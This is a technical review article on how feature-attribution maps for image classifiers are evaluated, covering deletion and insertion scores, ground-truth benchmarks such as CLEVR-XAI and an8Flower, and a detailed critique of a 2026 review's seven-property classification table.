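# Properties that classify evaluations of feature-attribution methods for image classifiers

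## Attribution maps and the difficulty of scoring them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and computes one number for each class, such as "goldfish" or "sheep". These numbers, called logits, can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function usually then converts them into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest number is the classifier's answer. The output doesn't include an explanation, and a network has millions of parameters, so reading through its calculations doesn't show which part of the image mattered.

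Feature-attribution methods are meant to supply that missing information. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) define an attribution method as a function of a model, an image and a class. Its result is an attribution map, or saliency map, which is an array that gives each pixel a number for its contribution to the score for that class. Software usually displays the map as a heatmap. The map depends on the class as well as the image. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a photograph of several sheep in which a standard network also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

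A person can work out the attribution map for a very simple classifier by hand. Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the score for some class is a weighted sum of the three brightness values.

| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | Weight × brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The score is 1.9, and the last column shows each pixel's share of it. Pixel 2 contributed most, and pixel 3 counted against the class. Turning pixel 2 black lowers the score by exactly 1.8. Black is the baseline here, the reference value that represents an absent pixel.

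The weights alone would rank pixel 1 first, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats both the weight and the product as natural attributions for a linear model. The weight gives the effect of making a pixel slightly brighter, while the product gives the pixel's contribution to this particular score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. One returns ten times a stake of $1,000, and the other grows $100,000 by five per cent. The first is the better place for the next dollar, but the second accounts for far more of the final capital. Ancona and colleagues also proved that, on a linear model, four gradient-based methods and blacking out one pixel at a time all give the same map. In a neural network, which is not linear, the effect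 of one pixel depends on the others, and a single number per pixel cannot record that.

### Three families of methods

*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) sorts the common attribution methods by how they work into backpropagation, class activation map and perturbation methods.

Backpropagation methods work backwards through the network, from the class score to the pixels. The simplest one takes the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, and drops the sign. Integrated Gradients begins at a baseline image $x'$, often black, moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, and averages the gradient of the class score $F_c$ on the way:

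$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions $A_i$ then add up to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) instead starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, keeping the total constant.

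Class activation maps combine the small grids of values that the layers of a convolutional network compute from an image, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM, the best-known method of this kind, takes the grids of a late layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and sets negative values to zero. The finished map is coarse and tends to be a blob, because each cell of a typical 7 × 7 grid covers a block 32 pixels wide in an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

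Perturbation methods alter the image and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the network's interior. Occlusion slides a grey patch across the image and records the drop in class probability at each position. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives a pixel a high value if the class probability tended to be high when that pixel was visible. LIME divides the image into superpixels (patches of neighbouring, similar pixels), switches off random sets of them, and fits a linear model to the outputs. SHAP uses a rule from game theory that defines a feature's attribution as its average effect on the output over every order in which the features could be added to the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for calculating this average exactly at about twenty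 features, so for images people estimate it from samples.

### The disagreement problem

These methods often produce different maps for the same classifier and photograph. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered it. They also measured it on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The correlation between the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001. For LIME and a sampling version of SHAP, the correlation was 0.90.

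The second number is weaker evidence of correct attributions than it appears. LIME and SHAP both ranked superpixels, of which an image has few, and both fit a linear model to the outputs for masked images. Because the methods are so similar, they can agree even when both are wrong.

Disagreement between maps also does not prove that a method is broken. Sarpong and Commey give an example in which the score is the product of two inputs, $x_1 x_2$, and both inputs equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input, because only that input differs from the baseline. Both calculations are correct, and the maps differ because they use different baselines.

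Someone with two conflicting attribution maps has to choose one or reject both. Krishna and colleagues showed such pairs to practitioners, and in 86% of the responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Judging attribution maps by whether they make sense to a person is unreliable, because a correct map can look wrong. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that detects tumours in X-rays, trained on a collection in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The classifier will learn to rely on the cross. A correct attribution map will therefore mark the cross and leave the tumour blank, and a doctor who sees it will call it a bad map.

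That map is faithful, meaning it matches what the classifier uses, but it is not plausible, because a person would expect something different. A map outlining the tumour would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would hide the defect that the doctor most needs to know about.

The example is invented, but hospitals do produce such marks. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The hospital system was a strong predictor of pneumonia, which appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and only 1.2% of those from another. Ranking patients by hospital system alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pneumonia network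 trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. The heatmaps came from the network that identified hospital systems, so they do not prove that the token influenced any pneumonia diagnosis. Most other regions of the image could also be used to identify the hospital system. Still, one would expect the drop at the third site if the pneumonia network had learned where its patients came from.

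Scoring maps against a box that people have drawn around the object has the same problem as relying on the doctor's eye. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier relies partly on the road, a map that marks the road is correct but loses points for it. Boxes are also easy to hit by chance. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) scored thirteen methods by whether the highest pixel of the map fell inside the object's box, a test that a randomly chosen pixel would have passed about 60% of the time. The rankings on eight networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, so the top method on one network is a poor guide to the top method on another.

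### Deletion and insertion scores

Another approach leaves human expectations out and tests the map on the classifier itself. The deletion score removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks the output for the class. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the output should collapse early. Petsiuk and colleagues take the area under the resulting curve. Gevaert and colleagues write it as an average over $L$ steps,

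$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} m(x_k)_c$$

where $x_k$ is the image without its $k$ highest-ranked pixels and $m(x_k)_c$ is the classifier's output for class $c$. Low is good. The insertion score runs the other way: it starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and a high average is good.

On the three-pixel image, removing pixels in the order of weight times brightness (2, 1, 3) takes the score from 1.9 to 0.1, then −0.4, then 0, for an average of −0.1. Removing them in the order of the weights alone (1, 2, 3) gives 1.4, −0.4 and 0, for an average of 0.33. Both deletion and insertion, which need no labelled answer, therefore rank the product above the weights alone. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion, where the product averages 2.0 and the weights alone average 1.57.

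The test works well in this example because a weighted sum behaves the same way on every input, including a black one. A neural network trained on photographs may respond erratically to an image full of black holes, because such an image is out of distribution. If the score for "goldfish" falls, the missing pixels may have carried the evidence, or the holes themselves may have caused the fall. Masking can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network may mistake an oval region restored to a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore started their insertion test from a blurred image, but kept constant values for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Gevaert and colleagues stop deleting at 15% of the pixels, which keeps the image closer to a normal one but leaves most of the map untested.

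*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a more drastic remedy called ROAR (Remove And Retrain). The experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the damaged images so that they are normal for it, and checks whether accuracy falls. Gevaert and colleagues object that this is no longer the same network. It can find evidence that the original ignored, and it may even learn from the shape of the removed regions. This objection seems decisive if the aim is to explain one particular classifier. ROAR measures something about the data, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ranking methods by ROAR scores alone can mislead.

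Even without retraining, scores can rank maps differently. Ancona and colleagues used deletion to compare two maps of a handwritten zero. The map made by blacking out single pixels did better for about the first twenty pixels deleted, and Integrated Gradients did better after that, so the result depended on when the test stopped. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more diffuse ones on insertion. The paper favors deletion because it stays closer to the real image, though the paper's own method also leads on the deletion score.

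A related measure, Average Drop, has a cruder flaw. It multiplies the image by the map and records how much the classifier's confidence falls. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map with the value 1 at every pixel leaves the image unchanged, so it gets the best possible score even though it explains nothing.

### Images with a known answer

All these measures work around the fact that nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph and an ordinary network. The alternative is to build images for which the correct map is known. Domeniconi and colleagues placed one of six kinds of geometric shape on crowded picture-book scenes. They drew the scenes for every class from the same pool, so the background could not help to tell the classes apart. Their classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on new images, so they must have been using the shape, and a map that marks the background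 is mistaken. The benchmark treats the shape's pixels as the ground truth, meaning the correct attribution, and scores a map by comparing it with them, without having to remove any pixels.

Benchmark results still depend on how the images are constructed. A black patch over a triangle on a black background leaves an ordinary-looking picture, while the same patch on a crowded scene leaves a hole, so an occlusion-based method may do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues sorted sixteen such benchmarks by seven properties and found no consensus in their results on which attribution method is best.

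## Seven properties used to classify sixteen benchmarks

The February 2026 review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues is, as far as its authors know, the first to compare ground-truth benchmarks with one another. It covers only image benchmarks, although similar ones exist for text and tabular data. It also excludes studies that ask people to judge attribution maps, because people may approve of an unfaithful map. The sixteen papers it reviews date from 2017 to 2024.

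The sixteen benchmarks are not a complete list. The reviewers do not describe how they searched for papers, and they leave out a benchmark that Adebayo and colleagues released in 2020, in which the background behind a dog or a bird always matched the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) and *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) both compare their own benchmarks with that one, and the review includes both of theirs. The reviewers built two of the sixteen themselves.

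### What the seven properties record

The type of visual element can be simple, complex or real. Simple elements are geometric shapes and letters. Kim and colleagues drew white letters and boxes, and Guidotti (2021) placed a small pattern in a grid of cells. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) drew circles and squares and trained a network to tell which covered more area. Complex elements combine several shapes into something that resembles a real object but is not a photograph. *FunnyBirds* (2023), a benchmark by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, has 50 invented bird species that differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2018) generated flowers whose petals or stems change colour from class to class. Real elements are images from standard collections such as ImageNet.

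Position is either random or predefined. Most predefined designs use a mosaic, a grid of whole images from different classes that the classifier receives as one image. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), Arias-Duart and colleagues (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) and Fresz, Lörcher and Huber (2024) all use mosaics of photographs. The reviewers also count BlockMNIST as a mosaic. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made it for *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* by stacking a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless patch in random order. The only predefined design without a mosaic comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017). Their images measure 5 × 5 pixels, and the class depends on the colours of the four corners and of the three middle pixels in the top row.

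A uniform background has a single colour. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) places rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. In a compositional background, the elements lie on a photograph or a generated texture. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) pastes dogs and backpacks into photographs of bedrooms and bamboo forests, and *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) draws cell-like shapes on three kinds of background. An image has no background if the tested elements fill it, as the photographs in a mosaic do.

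Two properties concern the correct answer. The first, the ground-truth definition, is how the designers arrive at that answer. Under "identity", the classifier's task is to recognise an element, so a correct map has to stay inside that element. Under "a priori", the designers decide beforehand how the elements should compare in importance. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), for example, trained a network to reproduce a formula that gives each kind of shape its own weight. Under "interventions", the experimenter removes an element and uses the resulting change in output as the answer. Only *FunnyBirds* uses this definition. The second property, the ground-truth value, is the form of the answer, which can be binary (each pixel matters or doesn't), relative (one part matters more than another) or multivalue (each pixel has a number, or at least a sign).

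The sixth property, which the reviewers call "generability", is whether users can build the test from their own images. The seventh is the measure used to compare a map with the correct answer. Spatial alignment measures calculate how much of the attribution, or how many of the top-ranked pixels, fall in the correct region. Statistical agreement measures compute a correlation between the map and the answer. Distribution-based measures treat both as distributions of attribution and calculate how much they overlap, or how much attribution would have to be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. Comparative measures calculate how attribution changes between two models or two images.

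This is the review's classification table, with authors and years in place of reference numbers. The review cites the 2022 journal or conference versions of the papers by Arras, Tjoa and Zhou. A question mark follows each entry that does not fit the benchmark's design.

| Benchmark | Element | Position | Background | Definition | Value | Reusable | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017 | simple | predefined | none (?) | identity | binary | no | spatial |
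| Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2018 | complex | random | uniform | identity | binary | no | spatial |
| Yang and Kim, 2019 | complex (?) | random | compositional | identity (?) | relative | no | comparative |
| Arras and colleagues, 2020 | complex (?) | random | uniform | identity | binary | no | spatial |
| Tjoa and Guan, 2020 | simple | random | compositional | identity | binary (?) | no | spatial |
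| Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021 | real | predefined | none | identity | binary | yes | spatial |
| Guidotti, 2021 | simple | random | uniform | identity | binary | no | spatial |
| Shah and colleagues, 2021 | real (?) | predefined | none | a priori (?) | binary | yes (?) | spatial |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | complex (?) | random (?) | compositional | identity | binary | no (?) | spatial |
| Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2022 | real | predefined | none | identity | binary | yes | spatial |
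| Kim and colleagues, 2022 | simple | random | uniform | identity | binary | no | spatial |
| Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022 | simple | random | uniform | a priori | multivalue (sign) | no | statistical |
| Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022 | real | predefined | none | identity | binary | yes | spatial |
| *FunnyBirds*, 2023 | complex | random | compositional | interventions | multivalue | no | spatial |
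| Fresz, Lörcher and Huber, 2024 | real | predefined | none | identity | binary | yes | spatial |
| Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024 | simple | random | uniform | a priori | multivalue | no | distribution |

### Checking the table against the papers

Eleven of the 112 entries carry a question mark. Some of them also contradict the review's own text.

The text correctly classifies Yang and Kim's benchmark as "a priori" and Shah and colleagues' as "identity", but the table swaps them. Both versions give twelve benchmarks by identity, three a priori and one by intervention, so the swap doesn't show in the totals. Both original papers use the phrase "a priori", so the classification has to be based on the benchmarks' designs. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the pasted object and another to name the scene, on the same images. They expect the object to receive more attribution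 in the first network than in the second, but they don't specify where all the attribution should lie. This comparison of importance is decided in advance, which makes the benchmark "a priori". In Shah and colleagues' benchmark, BlockMNIST, the digit alone determines the class and the patch carries no information. A correct map therefore stays on the digit, which makes the benchmark "identity".

The text is also correct about CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark of Arras and colleagues, which is classified as simple in the text but complex in the table. Its images contain only three geometric shapes, in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. The confusion may have come from the parts of the dataset named "simple" and "complex", but those names refer to questions. Arras and colleagues tested a network that answers questions about a picture, and they wrote 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex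 ones about the same 10,000 images. The review's bar chart of element types matches the text, with seven simple benchmarks and four complex ones, while the table has six simple and five complex.

The review's text mixes up two benchmarks in its passage on element types. Yang and Kim pasted in objects cut from other images, while Zhou and colleagues blurred, dimmed, recoloured, watermarked or added noise to photographs of birds. The passage attributes the pasting to Zhou and colleagues and the image modification to Yang and Kim. The review describes both benchmarks correctly elsewhere, so this looks like a mix-up of reference numbers.

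Even with the slip corrected, "complex" isn't a good label for either benchmark. The reviewers define complex elements as non-photographic, but Yang and Kim cut their objects from COCO, a collection of photographs that the review lists as a source of real images. Conversely, the table lists BlockMNIST as real, though it consists of small scans of handwritten digits next to a drawn patch. Shah and colleagues call their dataset "semi-real", and both Yang and Kim and Zhou and colleagues call theirs "semi-natural". The scheme needs a category for real material that the experimenter has rearranged or altered, because without one the reviewers had to put similar cases at opposite ends of the scale.

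The text gives the number of binary ground truths as ten but cites eleven papers, and the table lists twelve. The twelfth, Ross and colleagues, is correctly classified as binary because its correct answer is a set of pixels. "Relative" fits Tjoa and Guan better, because their correct answer has three levels: 0.9 for the feature that distinguishes a class, such as a bar across a cell, 0.4 for the rest of the cell, and 0 for the background. The two nonzero values express an order of importance that the designers chose. A binary mask would have to give the bar and the rest of the cell the same value, or leave one of them out. The right total is therefore eleven, made up of the papers cited in the text with Ross and colleagues replacing Tjoa and Guan.

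The classification of the benchmark by Ross and colleagues is also problematic for position and background. One passage of the review lists it among the benchmarks with random positions, but the table correctly labels its positions "predefined", because the pixels that decide the class never move. The table's "no background" label is harder to defend. It is supposed to mean that every pixel belongs to a tested element, and only 7 of the 25 pixels in these images do. The review's bar chart of backgrounds shows five compositional designs and five with no background, while the table has four and six, so the reviewers may have counted this benchmark as compositional at some stage.

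The position entry for Zhou and colleagues' benchmark is also doubtful. The blur covers the edge of the photograph, the dimming covers the centre, and the colour shift and the noise each fill a stripe whose limits are set by parameters. Only the watermark is placed at random, within a fixed rectangle. The ground truth is the whole rectangle, so its position is fixed too.

The reviewers call a benchmark reusable if people can build the test from their own data. Zhou and colleagues present a general procedure for altering a dataset and its labels, which they call domain-agnostic. It meets the reviewers' definition, yet the table marks it "no" for reuse. The table marks BlockMNIST "yes", although it is a ready-made dataset of digits. One could stack other images in the same way, but both benchmarks require the user to train a new classifier on the altered images. The mosaic of Arias-Duart and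 colleagues works with an existing classifier. The yes-or-no column does not show this difference, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to explain a particular network.

Some errors come from giving each paper a single row. Ross and colleagues built a second dataset of handwritten digits with a grey patch in the corner, which the row for their 5 × 5 images doesn't describe. Kim and colleagues repeated their tests on natural backgrounds, but the table records only the black background. One of Tjoa and Guan's three backgrounds is plain and dark. Each row is best read as a description of the paper's main dataset.

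### Broader schemes

Most classifications of explanation tests cover far more than benchmarks with a known answer, and they sort tests by the quality each one measures. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) summarises two of them. Nauta and colleagues list twelve qualities of an explanation, six of which a program can test without human judges. In the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky and colleagues sort more than 400 metrics into 41 families and five larger categories. They label each family by the quality it tests, the context it needs and the type of explanation it suits. For the review, they considered 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and included 362.

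Chen, Subhash and colleagues, in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, use four groups, which include faithfulness and sensitivity. They point out that different papers use one name for different quantities and different names for the same quantity, so that "robustness" in one paper may be "stability" in another. One of their sensitivity measures shows how much these schemes take in that the seven properties leave out:

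$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\ \|E(f,x') - E(f,x)\|$$

Here $E(f,x)$ is the map for model $f$ and image $x$, and $x'$ can be any image within a distance $r$ of $x$. The measure is the largest change in the map that a small change in the image can cause. It can be used with any photograph and any network because it doesn't require a correct map for comparison. But without that comparison, a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score of zero.

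Dembinsky and colleagues divide tests with a known answer into those where people mark the answer by hand and those that use synthetic data. All sixteen benchmarks belong to the synthetic group, so this scheme doesn't distinguish a mosaic of photographs from a white letter on a black square. The seven properties distinguish them by recording features of the images that can change a method's score. For example, occlusion-based methods may do well on a black background and badly on a crowded scene. A label such as "faithfulness" applies to both tests, so it can't explain the difference, but the background column suggests a cause that an experimenter could check by running the same shapes on both backgrounds.

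The seven properties do not record how a benchmark's designers know that the classifier uses the element they call correct. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti distinguish a ground truth about the data (the features that determine the label) from a ground truth about the model (the features that influence its output). The two differ whenever a network has learned something other than what its designers intended. Shah and colleagues checked by blanking the meaningless patch, which changed almost none of the predictions. Kim and colleagues compared images that differed in a single element. Zhou and colleagues reassigned the labels at random and then altered the photographs to match, so that a network could reach high accuracy only by using the alteration. Guidotti avoided the problem by writing the classifier as a simple pattern matcher. With the swap corrected, all four have the entry "identity",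 although the evidence for their correct answers differs greatly.

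## Correct answers defined by location

"Identity", the most common of the three ground-truth definitions, defines the correct answer by location. If a network has learned to report whether a picture contains a triangle, its attribution map for "triangle" should mark only the triangle. The correct answer is usually a binary mask, with a one at every pixel of the element that determines the class and a zero everywhere else. In their February 2026 review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard the other two definitions as derived from identity.

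Such a mask costs almost nothing to make, because the program that draws the picture has the position of every element. But the mask describes the picture, and an attribution map should describe the network. Four premises connect the two:

1. The element determines the label.
2. An accurate network must therefore use the element.
3. The network uses nothing else.
4. Every pixel of the element counts equally.

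A benchmark's designer can guarantee that a known part of each image determines its label. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, did this with an8Flower, which they believed to be the first dataset made for testing explanations. They objected to scoring a map against a whole object because that turns explanation into object detection. Each an8Flower image shows one artificial flower. In the six-class version, the classes differ in the colour of a single part. In the twelve-class version, the class depends on both the colour and which part has it. A mask marks the part that determines the class. A threshold turns the attribution map into ones and zeros, and the score is the number of pixels marked in both the map and the mask, divided by the number marked in either.

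The remaining premises are about what the network learned in training, and each can be false even if the network classifies every picture correctly.

### Two rules that fit the same pictures

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made 5 × 5 images in which either of two features is enough to determine the label. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither is true. A network can therefore classify every image correctly using only the corners or only the top row.

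The networks that Ross and colleagues trained learned the corner rule every time, whatever random weights they started from. To get the other rule, the experimenters added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $n$, and $x_{nd}$ is one input value of that image. $A_{nd}$ is 1 for inputs that the network should ignore and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting $A$ to 1 at the corners penalises the network when a small change in a corner pixel would change its output. With this penalty, the network switched to the top row, although over a wide range of settings it used a mixture of both rules. Marking the corners in roughly 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, was enough to cause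 the switch. When the experimenters penalised both the corners and the top row, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. This suggests that there is no third rule, but Ross and colleagues caution that accuracy may be misleading when the penalty is that strong.

The mask for these images covers all seven pixels. For a network that uses the corner rule, the correct map marks only the four corners. Its overlap with the mask is 4/7, or 0.57, while a map that marks all seven pixels gets 1, so the wrong map scores higher. Another option is to measure the share of attribution that falls inside the mask. The correct map then gets 1, but so does a map that marks only the top row, which this network ignores.

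Ross and colleagues identified each network's rule from its gradients and from LIME, which are both attribution methods. A more direct check would be to give the network a picture with matching corners and a repeated colour in the top row. This picture satisfies one rule and breaks the other, so the network's answer would show which rule it follows.

The result is clearer for Decoy MNIST, their set of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch depends on the digit in the training images and is random in the test images. The network that Ross and colleagues trained without a penalty reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test, while a network trained on plain digits reached 96% on its own test. The February review gives the digit as the correct answer for this dataset, but that answer is wrong for the network trained without a penalty, which relied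 on the patch. They could see this only because they had randomised the test patches. If the test patches had matched the digits, accuracy would probably have stayed near 99%, and a faithful map would have failed the benchmark without anyone noticing the error.

Many models can be equally accurate while using different features, which is known as the Rashomon effect. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) cites this effect as the reason not to trust a correct answer derived from the data when the network has been trained. If an attribution map misses the mask, the method may be at fault, or the network may have learned to use features outside the mask. This ambiguity is called the blame problem. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) illustrates it with a small network trained on synthetic data, whose behaviour does not match the importance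 scores taken from the data.

Designers can rule out most of these cases by making sure that nothing outside the element predicts the label. A classifier that uses only the rest of the picture then can't do better than guessing, so an accurate network must use the element at least in part. This argument seems sound to the extent that the designers have removed every other clue, but it does not show that the network uses only the element.

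### Evidence outside the mask

A network can depend on pixels that carry no information about the label by themselves. One example is a suppressor, which helps the network cancel noise in another input.

A mask can also leave out evidence that comes from the absence of something. Oramas and colleagues also applied their own attribution method to handwritten digits, and some of the maps marked empty space, such as a gap that distinguishes a 2 from a 0. The gap is reasonable evidence, because ink there would change the answer, but scoring the map against a mask of the pen strokes would count it as an error. The masks for the twelve-class flowers may have the same defect. If one class has red petals on a plain stem and another has plain petals on a red stem, the plain part helps to tell them apart, but the mask leaves it out.

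Arras and colleagues tested the premise on a larger scale with CLEVR-XAI, their benchmark of questions about rendered scenes. Each scene has three to ten objects, which often overlap. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" has exactly one target, because the question generator discards ambiguous questions. The same picture can have a different correct map for each question, so a method that marks everything that looks like an object will do badly. Arras and colleagues made the object masks by rendering every scene a second time with the lights off and each object in its own flat colour.

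The network answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly, and the comparison used only the correct answers. Arras and colleagues scored each map against a mask of the target and against a mask of all the objects. They repeated the target test on targets of at least 1,000 pixels, which excludes small objects and many that are partly hidden by others. The table gives the average share of attribution inside the mask for six of the methods, as of 2020. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works backward through the network.

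| Method | Target only | Target only, large targets | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Integrated Gradients put 71% of its attribution on the target, 26% on other objects and 3% on the background. The figures for LRP were 85%, 11% and 4%. LRP scores 14 points higher if attribution on other objects counts as a mistake, but if it doesn't, the two methods score about the same, with 97% for Integrated Gradients and 96% for LRP.

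Some of the attribution that falls outside the target object may not be an error. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network has to distinguish it from the large cyan sphere and the tiny cyan cube. The network in this experiment, a Relation Network, also combines the image features at every pair of positions with the question before summing the results, so most of its calculations involve something other than the target. Deleting one of the other objects from the scene and checking whether the answer's score changes would test whether that object affects the answer.

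Arras and colleagues defend the target mask with a different check. An object's colour is visible only on the object, so for colour questions the attribution should certainly fall on the target. They ran the test on colour questions alone and got nearly the same scores (0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients). They conclude that the network focuses on the target for every type of question. This is weak support because it uses attribution maps to justify the mask that is then used to grade attribution maps. It also doesn't show how the network picked out the target. Arras and colleagues concede that their masks leave out shadows, which the network could use to recognise shapes.

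More complicated questions have several possible correct answers, each a mask of a different width. One question is about the other objects that are the same size as a small brown sphere. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere. A wider one adds the other small objects, and the widest adds every object that any step of the question picks out, which here includes all the shiny ones. LRP's score rises from 0.82 with the narrowest mask to 0.91 with the widest, and Integrated Gradients' score rises from 0.67 to 0.87. The order of the methods hardly changes, but LRP's lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04.

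The size of the target has an even larger effect. With large targets only, LRP's lead over Gradient falls from 36 points to 9. Gradient moves from eighth to fourth place among the eleven methods in the full results, overtaking Integrated Gradients. Arras and colleagues attribute the higher scores to easier questions, and they found that scores also rise when the network is more confident. But restricting the test to very confident answers raised Gradient only from 0.49 to 0.51, so confidence can't account for much of its rise to 0.82 with large targets. A simpler explanation is that a blurred or noisy map spills a few pixels past the edge of the object, and this spill is a larger share of the total when the object is small. If so, a benchmark's ranking of methods depends partly on the size of its objects.

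### Rules that involve several elements

Kim and colleagues asked what happens when the classifier's rule involves more than one element. They had in mind a network that recognises a baseball bat by the presence of a hitter and a glove. Each of their images contains up to three objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They labelled the images by seven rules and trained a network on each. Two of the rules are simple. In one, the label is 1 if the large box is present, and in the other the letter alone decides. Another rule requires both boxes. The other four are conditional, such as this one:

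- If the large box is present, the label is 1 with the small box and 0 without it.
- If the large box is absent, the label is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B.

The letter can be A, B or missing, and each of the two boxes can be present or missing, so there are twelve kinds of image. Kim and colleagues tested every network on each kind that had a label under its rule. Comparing two kinds that differ in one object shows whether that object changes the network's answer. This is much better evidence about the network than overall accuracy, although it gets weaker as the rules get more complex. The networks with simple rules classified 100% of the test images of every kind correctly. Under the complex rules, accuracy was close to 100% for most kinds, and the lowest was 90%.

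Kim and colleagues counted a method as successful if it put more than half of its attribution on the correct objects. In the 2022 results, most methods did this on average under the simple rules, but Gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and a close relative of Guided Backprop did not. Even for the successful methods, adding an irrelevant object drew attribution away from the relevant one. Under the complex rules, every method's average fell, and only a version of LRP succeeded on every kind of image, for the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods compared, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not tell from its maps which rule the network followed.

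Part of the decline may come from the masks, which cannot mark an absent object. Under the conditional rule above, an image with the large box but no small box has label 0, and its mask marks the large box. The missing small box is just as responsible for the label, since adding it would change the label to 1.

This excuse doesn't apply to the worst failures. Thirteen of fifteen methods scored lowest under this rule on images with the large box and the letter B, and most of them gave the letter more attribution than the box. The network classified these images perfectly whether the letter was A, B or missing, so the letter made no difference to its answer, and the methods that favored the letter were wrong about the network.

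### Unequal pixels inside the mask

A binary mask also gives every pixel of an element the same value. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) point out in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* that an animal classifier may rely more on the face than on the tail, a difference that a mask of the animal doesn't capture.

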